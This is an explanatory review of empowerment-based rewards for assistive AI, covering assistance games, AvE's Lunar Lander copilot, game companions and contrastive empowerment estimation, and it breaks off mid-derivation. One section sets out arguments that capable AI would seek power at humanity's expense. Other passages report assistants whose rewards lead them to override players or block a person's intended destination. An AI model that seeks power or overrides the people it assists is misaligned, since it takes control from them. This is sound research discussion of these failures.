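# Empowerment and option-value objectives for assistive AI, and whether they can train conversational assistants

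## Helping someone whose goal is unknown, and what empowerment measures

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment is a measure, in bits, of how much influence an agent could have over what it later perceives. An agent is anything that perceives and acts, whether a person, an animal or a robot. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed the measure as a general motive for organisms and robots with no particular task. Other researchers have since applied it to assistance by rewarding a machine for increasing what a person is able to bring about, without telling it what the person wants.

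Such a reward is desirable because guessing a person's goal can do harm. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that operates four doors for a person heading for door C. The robot misreads her movements and opens door B. A robot that considered only which places she could reach would have opened both B and C. It would have left A closed because it is too small for her, and D closed because it leads to the same place as C. In a simulated version with heavy blocks on a grid, a mistaken robot could push a block onto the square the person was trying to reach. She then waited beside it, which gave the robot no new evidence, and the two stayed stuck.

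### Guessing the goal

Researchers usually state the problem in terms of reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. The state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. A policy is the agent's rule, possibly a random one, for choosing an action in each state. After each action the agent receives a numerical reward, and it learns by adjusting its policy to increase the expected total reward. Later rewards usually count slightly less than immediate ones.

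An assistance game places a person and a machine in one such problem. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the framework its best-known formal version. The game starts with a randomly drawn state and parameter θ, which represents what the person wants. The person sees θ, but the machine has only the prior probability of each value. At every step, both observe the state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. Because they share the reward, both gain when the machine learns θ, so the person has a reason to teach the machine.

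To play such a game well, the machine has to infer the person's goal by observing what the person does and shifting its belief towards the values of θ that would explain it. An older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, does this on the assumption that the person acts optimally, as though no machine were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this can be the wrong way for a person to act when a machine is learning from them. In their example, a person can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The reward is θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she acts as if alone, she makes two staples. A robot that began with all values of θ equally likely can then infer only that she prefers staples, so it makes 90 of them, for a joint reward of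 about 46.9. If she instead makes one of each, the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a joint reward of 51.

Goal inference works at some scale. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game inside a version of the block-building game Minecraft, where the hidden goal is a house and there are more than 10^400 possible goals. They tested assistants alongside a simulated builder on houses that neither had seen in training. The builder alone completed 70.8% of the house with about 200 placing and breaking actions. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, made almost no difference. Laidlaw and colleagues think this is because PPO had to learn to predict the goal and to act on that prediction at the same time, from a very noisy reward. Their own method separates predicting the goal from choosing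 actions, and searches ahead over possible moves. With this method, the pair completed 79.8% of the house, the builder used 158 actions, and the assistant built 27% of the structure. Human players also needed fewer actions with this assistant. When a player broke one block off a wall that the assistant had built too high, the assistant removed the other extra blocks.

That result required example houses to learn from and a model of how people build. An assistant that misunderstands how people signal what they want can perform poorly with them. Efficient learning also has a theoretical limit. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient procedures by which a person and an assistant, playing repeatedly, can learn to earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper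 also proves that no efficient procedure can guarantee a larger fraction in general, unless two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) raises a deeper doubt about θ itself. It objects that assistance games need a true utility function (a complete ranking of outcomes by how much the person values them) that exists and can be identified. The guarantee from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues has a related requirement that preferences, though they may change from round to round, follow a sequence fixed before play begins. Their paper also proves that learning has fundamental limits when an adversary can choose each preference based on earlier rounds. It is hard to assume a fixed sequence for a conversational assistant, because what it says in one turn may change what the person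 wants in the next.

### Measuring influence in bits

Empowerment does not use θ. It comes from information theory, the mathematics that Claude Shannon developed in 1948 for sending signals over unreliable lines. A simple example is a panel with four buttons, each of which opens the door to a different room.

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

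$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

If all four rooms are equally likely to open, the entropy is 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which one opened. If the same room opens every time, the entropy is zero.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. It equals the uncertainty about Y minus the uncertainty that remains once X is known:

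$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X).$$

A channel is the link between a signal sent and a signal received, described by the probability of each received signal given each sent one. The mutual information across a channel depends partly on how the sender uses it. A sender who always transmits the same symbol conveys nothing over a perfect line. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input:

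$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

Klyubin and colleagues treated an agent's body and surroundings as a channel of this kind. The signal sent is a sequence of n actions, and the signal received is what the agent's sensors register after the last of them. With $A_t^n$ for the actions starting at time t and $S_{t+n}$ for the later sensor reading, empowerment is

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n;\, S_{t+n}).$$

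The maximum is over every way the agent might choose its actions, so it depends on what the agent could do and holds even if no one acts that way.

Because the channel ends at the agent's sensors, influence that the agent cannot perceive does not add to its empowerment. An agent with a hundred actions has zero empowerment if it cannot perceive any difference between their results. *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, gives the example of a neurosurgeon who can see that a patient is able to make a certain neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result, that ability adds nothing to the patient's own empowerment. Empowerment is also zero after death, because every action then has the same effect.

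*Empowerment: An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when actions have no random effects, empowerment depends only on how many distinguishable states the agent can reach. Each action sequence leads to exactly one result, so no uncertainty remains once the actions are known, and H(S | A) is zero. The mutual information therefore equals H(S), the entropy of the result. With N reachable states, this entropy has a maximum of log₂ N, which the agent attains by choosing its actions so that every state is equally likely.

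The four-button panel therefore gives the person using it log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If two of the buttons open the same room, only three rooms remain distinguishable, and empowerment drops to log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Pressing all four buttons equally often would give only 1.5 bits of mutual information, because the shared room would open half the time. To reach the maximum, each room must open a third of the time, for example by giving each of the duplicate buttons a sixth of the presses.

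Chance also lowers empowerment. If the panel is a single two-way switch that always opens whichever of two rooms she selects, her empowerment is 1 bit. If the switch opens the wrong room 10% of the time, knowing how she set it still leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about which room opened, so her empowerment is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. This switch works 90% of the time but gives little more than half the empowerment of a reliable one, so empowerment in bits doesn't measure the probability of getting what one wants.

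A person's empowerment also depends on what she knows. Suppose each of two buttons opens one of two rooms, and a coin toss each morning decides which button opens which. A person who knows the day's wiring has 1 bit of control. A person who doesn't know it has none, because as far as she can tell, either button opens either room with probability one half. Salge and colleagues state more generally that empowerment calculated without knowing the state of the world is never larger than the average empowerment of an agent that knows it. A helper could therefore raise a person's empowerment by telling her something true, such as how the buttons are wired, without changing the wiring. This is why the measure might apply to conversational assistants.

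### How far ahead to look

Whoever applies the measure must choose the number of steps n, called the horizon. Klyubin and colleagues began with an open grid in which an agent can step in four directions or stay put. The agent can reach 5 cells in one step (2.32 bits), 13 in two steps (3.70 bits) and 61 in five steps (5.93 bits). They then added a box that the agent can push. If the agent perceives the box, five-step empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits close to it, because the agent can end in the same cell with the box in different places. If the agent cannot perceive the box, five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without the box.

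They also mapped a walled maze of 100 cells. With a horizon of one step, only adjacent walls affect a cell's empowerment. With ten steps, the values range from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and cells a short walk from the rest of the maze tend to score high. Salge and colleagues point out that with a horizon of 100 steps, the agent could get from any cell to any other, so every cell would have the same empowerment, log₂ 100, and the measure would give no reason to prefer one to another. An assistant rewarded for someone's empowerment misses consequences just beyond the horizon if the horizon is short, and if it is very long, the assistant's help may make no difference to the score.

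### What a person could do and what she does

The 2005 definition concerns what an agent could do. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls this potential empowerment, and uses "effective empowerment" for the mutual information that an agent's actual policy produces. Ji and colleagues credit the distinction to earlier work by Philippe Capdepuy. For example, a hiker raises her potential empowerment by climbing to a peak from which many trails descend, and she exercises effective empowerment when she walks down different trails on different days. Ji and colleagues note that the two are sometimes confused, and that the methods which scale to large problems mostly maximise effective empowerment.

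Suppose a person using the working four-button panel presses the kitchen button 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. Her effective empowerment is the mutual information between her presses and the rooms. Because the buttons never fail, this equals the entropy of her presses: 0.97 × log₂(1/0.97) + 3 × 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01), or about 0.24 bits. Her potential empowerment is still 2 bits, because she can choose any of the four rooms. Effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment, so Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, uses it as a lower-bound estimate of capacity.

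Potential and effective empowerment can reward an assistant for very different actions. Suppose the assistant installs a fifth button to a fifth room, and she never presses it. Her potential empowerment rises from 2 to 2.32 bits, while her effective empowerment stays at 0.24. If the assistant instead gets her to press all four original buttons equally often, her effective empowerment jumps to 2 bits, but she can reach no new rooms and now spends three quarters of her presses on rooms she had little use for. An assistant rewarded for effective empowerment therefore has an incentive to change the person's habits, which may be easier for a conversational assistant than changing the options available to her.

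### From one's own empowerment to someone else's

In its original use, empowerment was something an agent sought for itself. This is harmless in a small robot in a maze, but in a capable AI system it is close to what many safety researchers fear. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out the argument, made by Nick Bostrom, Joe Carlsmith and others, that power helps with a very wide range of goals, so artificial agents with very different goals would have a motive to seek it, at humanity's expense and possibly to the point of catastrophe. The argument has critics. It also treats power as a means, whereas an agent rewarded for its own empowerment would seek control even without any further goal. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) examines an idealised agent with unlimited computing power and finds that its pursuit of high-empowerment states often takes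 the form of power-seeking, which may bring it into conflict with human interests. That result is conceptual and rests on assumptions that no real system meets. A more practical reason for concern comes from work by Capdepuy and colleagues, summarised by Salge and colleagues, which found that when several agents share an environment, in some settings one can raise its empowerment only by lowering another's.

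For assistance, the proposal applies the same formula to the person's actions and perceptions instead of the machine's. The machine computes the capacity of the channel from her actions to the states she later finds herself in, and its reward rises with that capacity. The calculation maximises over her actions only hypothetically. The machine does not choose what she does, but it can alter the channel, for example by unlocking a door or repairing the faulty switch. Taking control away from her now reduces its reward. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) responds to the danger of power-seeking AI by proposing that AI maximise human power, partly because this depends on understanding cause and effect much more than on understanding what people mean or value.

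Rewarding a machine for a person's empowerment instead of its own does not fully remove the worry about power-seeking. The machine can expand someone's options more easily if it has power itself, so the instrumental argument still applies, and the reward counters this only to the extent that the machine's power reduces the person's measured empowerment. Salge and colleagues also warn that an algorithm that maximises empowerment will not seek out a desired state with low empowerment, and people sometimes want to be in a dead end, such as a bedroom at night. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* adds that channel capacity ignores people's bounded rationality and whether they attain their goals, and that it provides no way to add up the empowerment of several people. Related proposals reward an assistant for option value, the value of keeping a choice open until a person knows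 more about what they want.

### Why exact computation fails

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut each published in 1972, is a standard way to compute channel capacity for small problems. It starts with a guess at how often to use each action, normally all equally. It scores each action by how far that action's results differ from the average results under the current guess. Then it multiplies each action's probability by 2 raised to its score, rescales the probabilities to add up to one, and repeats until the estimate of capacity stops changing.

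On the panel with two duplicate buttons, every button starts with a probability of one quarter. The shared room opens half the time, so each duplicate button scores log₂(1/0.5) = 1. Each of the other two scores log₂(1/0.25) = 2. The average score, 1.5 bits, is the first estimate. Multiplying each duplicate's probability by 2 and each of the others by 4, then rescaling, gives one sixth to each duplicate and one third to each of the others. All four buttons now score log₂ 3, so the estimate is 1.585 bits, which is correct after one round. Noisy channels generally take more rounds.

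The algorithm works on a table that quickly becomes too large, with a row for every action sequence and a column for every resulting state. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the number of rows as the number of single actions raised to the power n, where n is the number of steps. Five actions over ten steps make 9.8 million sequences, and over twenty steps about 95 trillion. There can be even more columns. The Minecraft grid that Laidlaw and colleagues used has 1,100 cells with ten possible contents each, which allows 10^1100 arrangements of blocks, not counting the players' positions. The algorithm also requires the probabilities in the table to be known, and nobody knows them for a person's actions in an ordinary room, let alone in a conversation.

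Approximations only partly ease this. Salge and colleagues describe one that keeps the few short action sequences that contribute most to empowerment, extends them by a few steps, and prunes again. Another approach is to sample possible futures at random. Du and colleagues did this on their grid of heavy blocks, where the person was simulated, but judged that sampling required too much computation for user studies in general. For their own study with real people, they used a cruder substitute that a computer could evaluate while someone was at the controls.

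## The first assistants rewarded for a person's control

Game researchers tried increasing someone else's empowerment before anyone tested the idea on human users. Designers usually script a game's computer-controlled companions by hand, and the scripts fail when the game changes in a way nobody planned for. In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016) built an unscripted companion for a small dungeon game, where the player walks through rooms and corridors, fights enemies and tries to reach a goal. The player, the companion and the enemies take turns, and each can step, shoot or wait.

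On each turn, the companion went through its possible actions, estimated what might follow from each, and chose the one with the highest expected value of

$$0.5\,\mathcal{E}_P + 0.2\,\mathcal{E}_C + 0.3\,\mathcal{E}_T.$$

$\mathcal{E}_P$ is the player's empowerment and $\mathcal{E}_C$ is the companion's own. $\mathcal{E}_T$ is transfer empowerment, the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to what the player later perceives. Guckelsberger and colleagues call this scheme coupled empowerment maximisation. They found the weights by experiment.

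This sum produced much of what players want from a companion. The companion shot an enemy that was about to kill the player, because a dead player has no empowerment. It did this whenever the sum gave her empowerment some weight. It also avoided blocking her way. Transfer empowerment made it follow her. A companion that maximized only its own empowerment would have stayed in the middle of a room while she walked on, because a narrow corridor leaves few possible moves.

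The sum also produced behaviour that needed correcting. In many games a badly wounded character fights as well as a healthy one, so the player's empowerment stays the same until she dies. The companion looked only two turns ahead, so it ignored attacks that would take longer to kill her. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this by making a character's actions less reliable as its health fell, so every wound reduced its empowerment. The companion also treated all the player's possible actions as equally likely, including shooting it, so it tended to flee from her line of fire. The researchers corrected this with a "trust" rule, which removed from the calculation any action of hers that would probably kill the companion.

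When enemies threatened both characters at once and the player could survive a hit, the companion saved itself, let the player take the hit, and then killed her attacker. When the next hit would have killed her, it sacrificed itself. The evidence is qualitative. Guckelsberger and colleagues designed a scenario for each duty they expected of a companion and described what the companion did. They left the study of human players' experience to later research.

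### A substitute for Asimov's laws

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied similar quantities to physical robots. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm, and require it to obey them and protect itself. To follow these laws, a robot would have to understand words such as "harm", whose meaning people dispute in court. Salge and Polani therefore looked for numbers that a robot could calculate without language. They matched the person's empowerment to the law against harm, the robot's own empowerment to self-protection, and a form of transfer empowerment to obedience. They present these as secondary guides for a robot that already has a main task, and do not claim that they form a complete ethics.

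In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's path but does not affect the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because she can then walk past. This gives the robot an incentive to block the beam without any programmed rule about lasers or making way for people, but only when she is close enough to cross the beam within the horizon.

The dungeon companion's transfer empowerment ran from the companion's actions to the player's perceptions. Salge and Polani reverse it to run from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. They point out that two agents often cannot both control the same thing, so a robot rewarded for its influence on a person may take control away from her. Rewarding the robot for her influence on it instead encourages it to stay where she can affect it and to respond to her predictably. The measure requires only that the robot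 be consistent, not that a particular response follow a particular gesture, so the person could learn how it responds to each gesture and use her gestures as commands. The direction matters for a conversational assistant too, since nearly everything it does changes what the user perceives.

Salge and Polani acknowledge that the robot needs a model of what the person can do and perceive, and that the choice of model determines which of her abilities it protects. If the model includes only her position, the robot will protect only her freedom to move. A robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet or keep her from falling into a pit. But it would count an environmental law only as a loss of freedom, because the law restricts people now to prevent damage years later.

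Researchers usually calculate empowerment by fixing each sequence of actions at the start and working out where it leads, which leaves out any reaction to what happens on the way. Salge and Polani note that this omits much of the interaction between two agents who respond to each other. Their own examples are simulations that demonstrate the principle, with no human participants.

### Putting a person's empowerment into the reward

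Du and colleagues moved from such demonstrations to a learning assistant, and believe that theirs was the first to help real users by means of empowerment. In their method, Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), a robot learns by reinforcement learning from the reward

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}}\cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h),$$

where $s_a$ is the robot's state and $s_h$ is the person's. The original reward covers whatever the robot should do regardless of her goal, such as avoiding collisions. The coefficient $c_{\text{emp}}$, which is zero or more, sets how much her empowerment counts against the rest.

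The empowerment term does not include a goal. In the four-door example, it rises only when the robot opens door B or C. The robot needs no model of how the person makes decisions, because it treats her movements as part of how its surroundings change.

Du and colleagues wanted an assistant that would let the person act for herself. In their example, a person is trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry her to the far end or move the objects. If it were rewarded only for her arrival, both options would earn the same reward. Moving the objects raises her empowerment, because she can then walk down the hallway, come back, or stop halfway.

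### Measuring control by how far outcomes scatter

Du and colleagues estimated empowerment on their grid by sampling random futures and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. This does not work when positions are continuous. Almost no two simulated flights of a spacecraft end at exactly the same point, so the count would equal the number of flights.

Du and colleagues replace empowerment in the reward with a proxy, the variance of the end states. To calculate it, they simulate several random sequences of actions from the current state and measure how widely the final positions scatter. They checked the proxy on a simulated pendulum whose true empowerment values were already known. The proxy and true empowerment were both highest when the pendulum was balanced upright and comparatively low when it had too little energy to swing over the top. They left a rigorous study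 of the proxy to later work.

The proxy assumes that random disturbances are equally strong in every state and weak compared with the effects of actions. This assumption is necessary because the proxy uses variance to estimate the uncertainty about the outcome, but doesn't subtract the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. If strong gusts throw a spacecraft in random directions whatever the pilot does, its final positions vary widely and the proxy is high, even though the pilot has almost no control and her empowerment is close to zero.

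Even without noise, variance can be a misleading proxy for empowerment because it depends on how far apart the end positions are. For example, one person might be able to reach only two places, 10 metres apart, while another can reach eleven places spaced a metre apart along the same line. If each person reaches all of their places equally often, the variance of their end positions is 25 for the first and 10 for the second. The first person scores higher on the proxy, but her empowerment is 1 bit, compared with 3.46 bits for the second. An assistant trained on the proxy might therefore give people a few distant options rather than many nearby ones. Later researchers replaced the proxy with estimates of empowerment learned from data.

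### Freeing a person trapped by blocks

Du and colleagues first compared empowerment with goal inference on a grid. A simulated person heads straight for a goal square, but blocks she cannot move surround her. The robot can push a block into any free neighbouring square. It sees the person and the blocks but not the goal, and it assumes she can step into any free neighbouring square. In the two set-ups, she starts either in a corner behind two blocks or in the centre with blocks on all four sides. They tested each assistant in 100 trials with randomly placed goals and counted a trial as failed if she had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

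The goal-inference robot kept a probability for each candidate goal and updated it after every move the person made. Du and colleagues tested it with three kinds of candidate list: two squares including the true goal, two squares without it, and every square on the grid. They also ran an ideal robot that knew the goal.

| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps |
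|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Variance proxy | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
| Robot that knows the goal | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |

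With a short and correct list, goal inference was the best method, and the person reached the goal from the centre in little more than half the steps she needed with the empowerment robot. With a wrong or very long list, goal inference failed in about half of the trials from the centre, while the empowerment robot never failed. The averages leave out failed trials, so the 2.27 steps for the long list cover only the trials in which the person reached the goal.

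Goal inference failed when the robot pushed a block onto the goal square. The person could only wait beside it, and her waiting did not change the robot's beliefs about her goal. An empowerment robot would have moved the block, because a block next to her reduces the number of squares she can reach. Du and colleagues suggest combining the methods, so that a robot infers the goal when it can and otherwise increases the person's empowerment.

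The strength of this evidence against goal inference depends on the version tested. A robot with a better model of people might have inferred from the person's waiting that her goal was under the block. That would help with the long list, which always contained the true goal, but not with a short list that lacked it. The task also favored the empowerment robot, because the person's only difficulty was being shut in, and freeing her was likely to help wherever she was going.

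### Landing a simulated spacecraft

In their study with human players, Du and colleagues used Lunar Lander, a simple game in which the player fires a main engine and side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. People find it very hard because the craft drifts and tips faster than they can correct it. A program called the copilot received the player's commands and could replace them. In the earlier system that Du and colleagues built on, the copilot overrode a command only if another action's predicted reward was higher by a set margin.

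The copilot received the craft's position, speed and tilt, along with the player's last 20 commands, but not the flags' location. Its original reward depended on landing at the flags, so training still gave it information about the goal. The experiment therefore tested whether adding an empowerment term improves a copilot that is already learning from that reward to infer where the player wants to land. It did not test empowerment as the whole reward.

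Du and colleagues calculated the extra term by simulating ten random flights from each state and taking the variance of the craft's final positions. The term measures how freely the craft can move and does not separate the player's influence from the copilot's. They acknowledge that the player's and copilot's empowerment are coupled because both fly the same craft. They expected the term to help because a stable craft is easier for a person to fly.

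They began with imperfect simulated pilots and tried coefficients from 0.00001 to 10 for the empowerment term, of which 0.001 worked best. One pilot gave a wrong command 30% of the time. It landed 11.6% of its flights alone, 8.5% with an ordinary copilot and 30.7% with a copilot that had the empowerment term. The term also raised successful landings from 5.9% to 9.7% for a pilot that did nothing, and from 2.8% to 10.8% for one that only steered sideways. It did not help a pilot that kept repeating its previous command, which landed 38.4% of flights with the ordinary copilot and 37.3% with the empowerment copilot. These results are for the best copilot found for each pilot, averaged over ten training runs.

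Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then took part. After 25 practice games, each played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. Du and colleagues varied which copilot came first so that practice would not favour either. Both copilots had trained for 500 games with the simulated pilot that repeats its commands, and they kept learning as each person played. The players landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, a difference that would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 such studies.

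The success rate roughly doubled, although two thirds of the games still failed. With the empowerment term, the copilot slowed and steadied the craft, whereas without it the copilot sometimes took over and swung the craft away from where the player was steering. The copilot did this stabilising without the explicit rules that engineers often write for shared controls.

It is less clear whether the players felt more in control. Their average agreement that they had sufficient control over the craft rose from 3.6 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale. The p-value was 0.025, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about one in 40 studies if the copilots were equal. But the survey had seven such statements, and testing more statements makes a chance finding more likely. The standard Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of comparisons,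 which gives 0.175, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only one difference remained significant after the correction. Players agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55).

Other answers suggest that players gave up some control in exchange for stability. Agreement that the copilot often overrode useful commands fell from 5.35 to 4.5 with the empowerment copilot, but this change was also not significant after correction. The lower score is still above the midpoint of the scale, so players on average agreed that the empowerment copilot did this. In their comments, they described a steadier craft that responded less to their left and right thrusters. Most found this workable. When asked whether they preferred the empowerment copilot, players most often chose the strongest agreement, though the average was only 4.9.

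### When the person wants fewer options

Du and colleagues kept the coefficient small, at 0.001, because raising it made the copilot put more effort into keeping the craft steady. When they set it too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, so the craft never landed.

They attribute this to giving stability too much weight, but the loss of options on landing also explains it. A craft in the air can reach many positions and landing ends its flight, so a copilot rewarded only for the range of positions the craft can reach has no reason to land. Landing is the kind of low-empowerment goal that Salge and colleagues warned about.

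Such conflicts are rarer in games where players succeed by gaining resources and powers. *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018), a sequel to the work on dungeon companions, predicts that companions will behave sensibly in any game where progress towards a goal also increases the player's options. In a strategy game, for example, gathering resources and building units both give the player more to do. The sequel also reverses the aim to create adversaries, which reduce the player's empowerment while increasing their own. A designer can therefore get a helper or an enemy from nearly the same calculation.

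Many ordinary goals, like landing, require a person to give up options on purpose, as when they sign a lease, finish a report or go to bed. In Lunar Lander, the original reward encouraged the copilot to land, and a small coefficient kept empowerment from outweighing that reward. Du and colleagues chose the coefficient by trying many values and counting successful landings, which they could do because they knew what success was. An assistant that doesn't know the person's goal can't count successes to choose a coefficient.

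### Counting another agent's choices

A year after AvE, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, approached the same problem by rewarding a helper for how much choice another agent has. They call the other agent the leader. The helper does not know the leader's goal and receives no reward when the leader reaches it. They proposed three measures of choice, each cheaper to calculate than the one before:

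- Discrete choice is the number of different states that the leader could be in after n steps. It is easy to understand but impractical when there are very many states, and it counts a state that the leader almost never enters the same as one it enters daily.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps. It takes into account how likely each state is, and a computer can estimate it from samples.
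- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action. It equals entropic choice one step ahead, provided that actions have no random effects and no two actions lead to the same state.

The measures differ on the panel of four buttons that open four rooms. The person who nearly always presses the kitchen button has a discrete choice of 4, because she could end up in any of the rooms, but her entropic choice and effective empowerment are each only about 0.24 bits. If two of the buttons open the same room and she presses all four equally often, her immediate choice is 2 bits but her entropic choice is 1.5 bits, because immediate choice counts the duplicate button as a separate option.

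Like effective empowerment, entropic and immediate choice depend on what the leader actually does, so they give a helper the same questionable incentive. A leader who is undecided between four rooms scores higher than one who knows which room it wants. Entropic choice also does not distinguish control from luck. If a faulty panel opened rooms at random, entropic choice would reach its maximum of 2 bits, but empowerment would be zero.

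Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their helpers in grid worlds with doors and dead ends, a foraging game, a game of tag where the helper could protect the leader from pursuers, and environments built around resources. For comparison, they trained other helpers on the leader's own reward, a direct measure of how well the leader is doing. The helpers rewarded for giving the leader more choices performed about as well, and sometimes better, possibly because they got more frequent feedback. A leader may earn its reward only occasionally, but its range of choices can change with every step. The leaders were artificial agents, so the results do not show whether people would welcome such help.

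The helpers also failed in ways that follow from the reward. In one case, the helper blocked a dead end. Few moves are available inside a dead end, so keeping the leader out can increase the helper's reward, even if what the leader wants is in there. In another case, the helper left a door shut. Opening a door increases the reward only if the leader could get through it within n steps, so when n is small, the helper may gain nothing by opening one for a leader still some distance away.

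These failures call for opposite changes to the horizon. A longer horizon rewards the helper for opening distant doors, but it can also give the helper more reason to keep the leader out of places with few exits. Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran AvE in the same grid worlds and found that it worked only at some horizons. A designer who picks the horizon by trial and error has to check whether the leader reached its goal, which again requires knowing the goal.

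## Estimating empowerment with contrastive learning

AvE needs a simulator because it calculates its variance proxy by playing out random futures from the current state. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces the proxy with an estimate of mutual information, which neural networks learn from recorded experience without a simulator or model of the world. The method is called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). A successor representation summarises which states tend to follow the present one.

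ESR estimates effective empowerment, the influence a person's actions have given how she actually behaves. Estimating potential empowerment would require knowing what would happen if she behaved in ways she may never try, and the assistant only has records of what she does. ESR's estimate may therefore be far below the influence she could have. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* that the empowerment of an agent's current policy can be a very weak bound on the maximum. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) get closer to the maximum by having an artificial agent practise many different skills from each kind of situation, but an assistant can hardly ask a person to do this.

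Klyubin and colleagues measured the influence of a sequence of n actions on the state right after the last one. Myers and colleagues measure the influence of a single action on the state K steps later, where K is drawn from a geometric distribution. Each value of K is γ times as likely as the one before, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If γ is 0.9, K averages about ten steps. A door 15 steps from the person then still counts a little, whereas a fixed horizon of five steps would leave it out.

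Write $s_t$ for the current state, $a^H_t$ for the person's action and $s^+$ for the later state. The influence of her action is

$$I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(s^+ \mid s_t, a^H_t)}{p(s^+ \mid s_t)}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over what actually happens. The top of the fraction is the probability of the later state given what she did. The bottom is its probability averaged over everything she might have done in that situation. ESR's full objective adds up this quantity over time, and counts later moments slightly less than earlier ones. The assistant therefore has a reason to act now in ways that will give her more influence later.

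### Matching moments to futures

It is hard to learn either probability directly when a state is an image or a grid full of movable blocks. Contrastive learning avoids the problem by training a model to tell true pairs from mismatched pairs, which turns out to yield ratios of probabilities. ESR learns three representations, each a list of 100 numbers:

- $\phi(s, a^R, a^H)$ represents the current state together with the assistant's action $a^R$ and the person's action $a^H$.
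- $\phi'(s, a^R)$ represents the current state and the assistant's action, without the person's.
- $\psi(s^+)$ represents a later state.

To score how well a moment matches a later state, the model takes the inner product of their two lists, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Each round of training uses N moments from the record, along with a state that really followed each one. If $x_i$ represents moment i and $y_i$ represents its true future, training maximises the symmetrised InfoNCE objective,

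$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_i\cdot y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_j\cdot y_i}}\right].$$

The left fraction is the probability the model gives to the true future of moment i among N futures. The right fraction is the probability it gives to the true moment, given future i, among N moments. A model that guessed blindly would score 1/N on both. ESR applies the objective twice, once to pair $\phi$ with $\psi$ and once to pair $\phi'$ with $\psi$.

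In this matching problem, one of the N candidate futures followed moment x, and the others come from elsewhere in the record. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate g is the true one is proportional to p(g | x)/p(g), where p(g) is how common g is in the whole record. For example, a kitchen is a good guess if people are in the kitchen more often after moment x than in general. To maximise the left-hand fraction, the model must therefore make $e^{x\cdot y}$ proportional to this ratio.

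The left-hand fraction alone would allow a different factor of proportionality for every moment, because multiplying all the scores for one moment by the same number leaves the fraction unchanged. The right-hand fraction compares different moments with each other and so removes that freedom. Once training has converged, only a single constant is left in each pairing:

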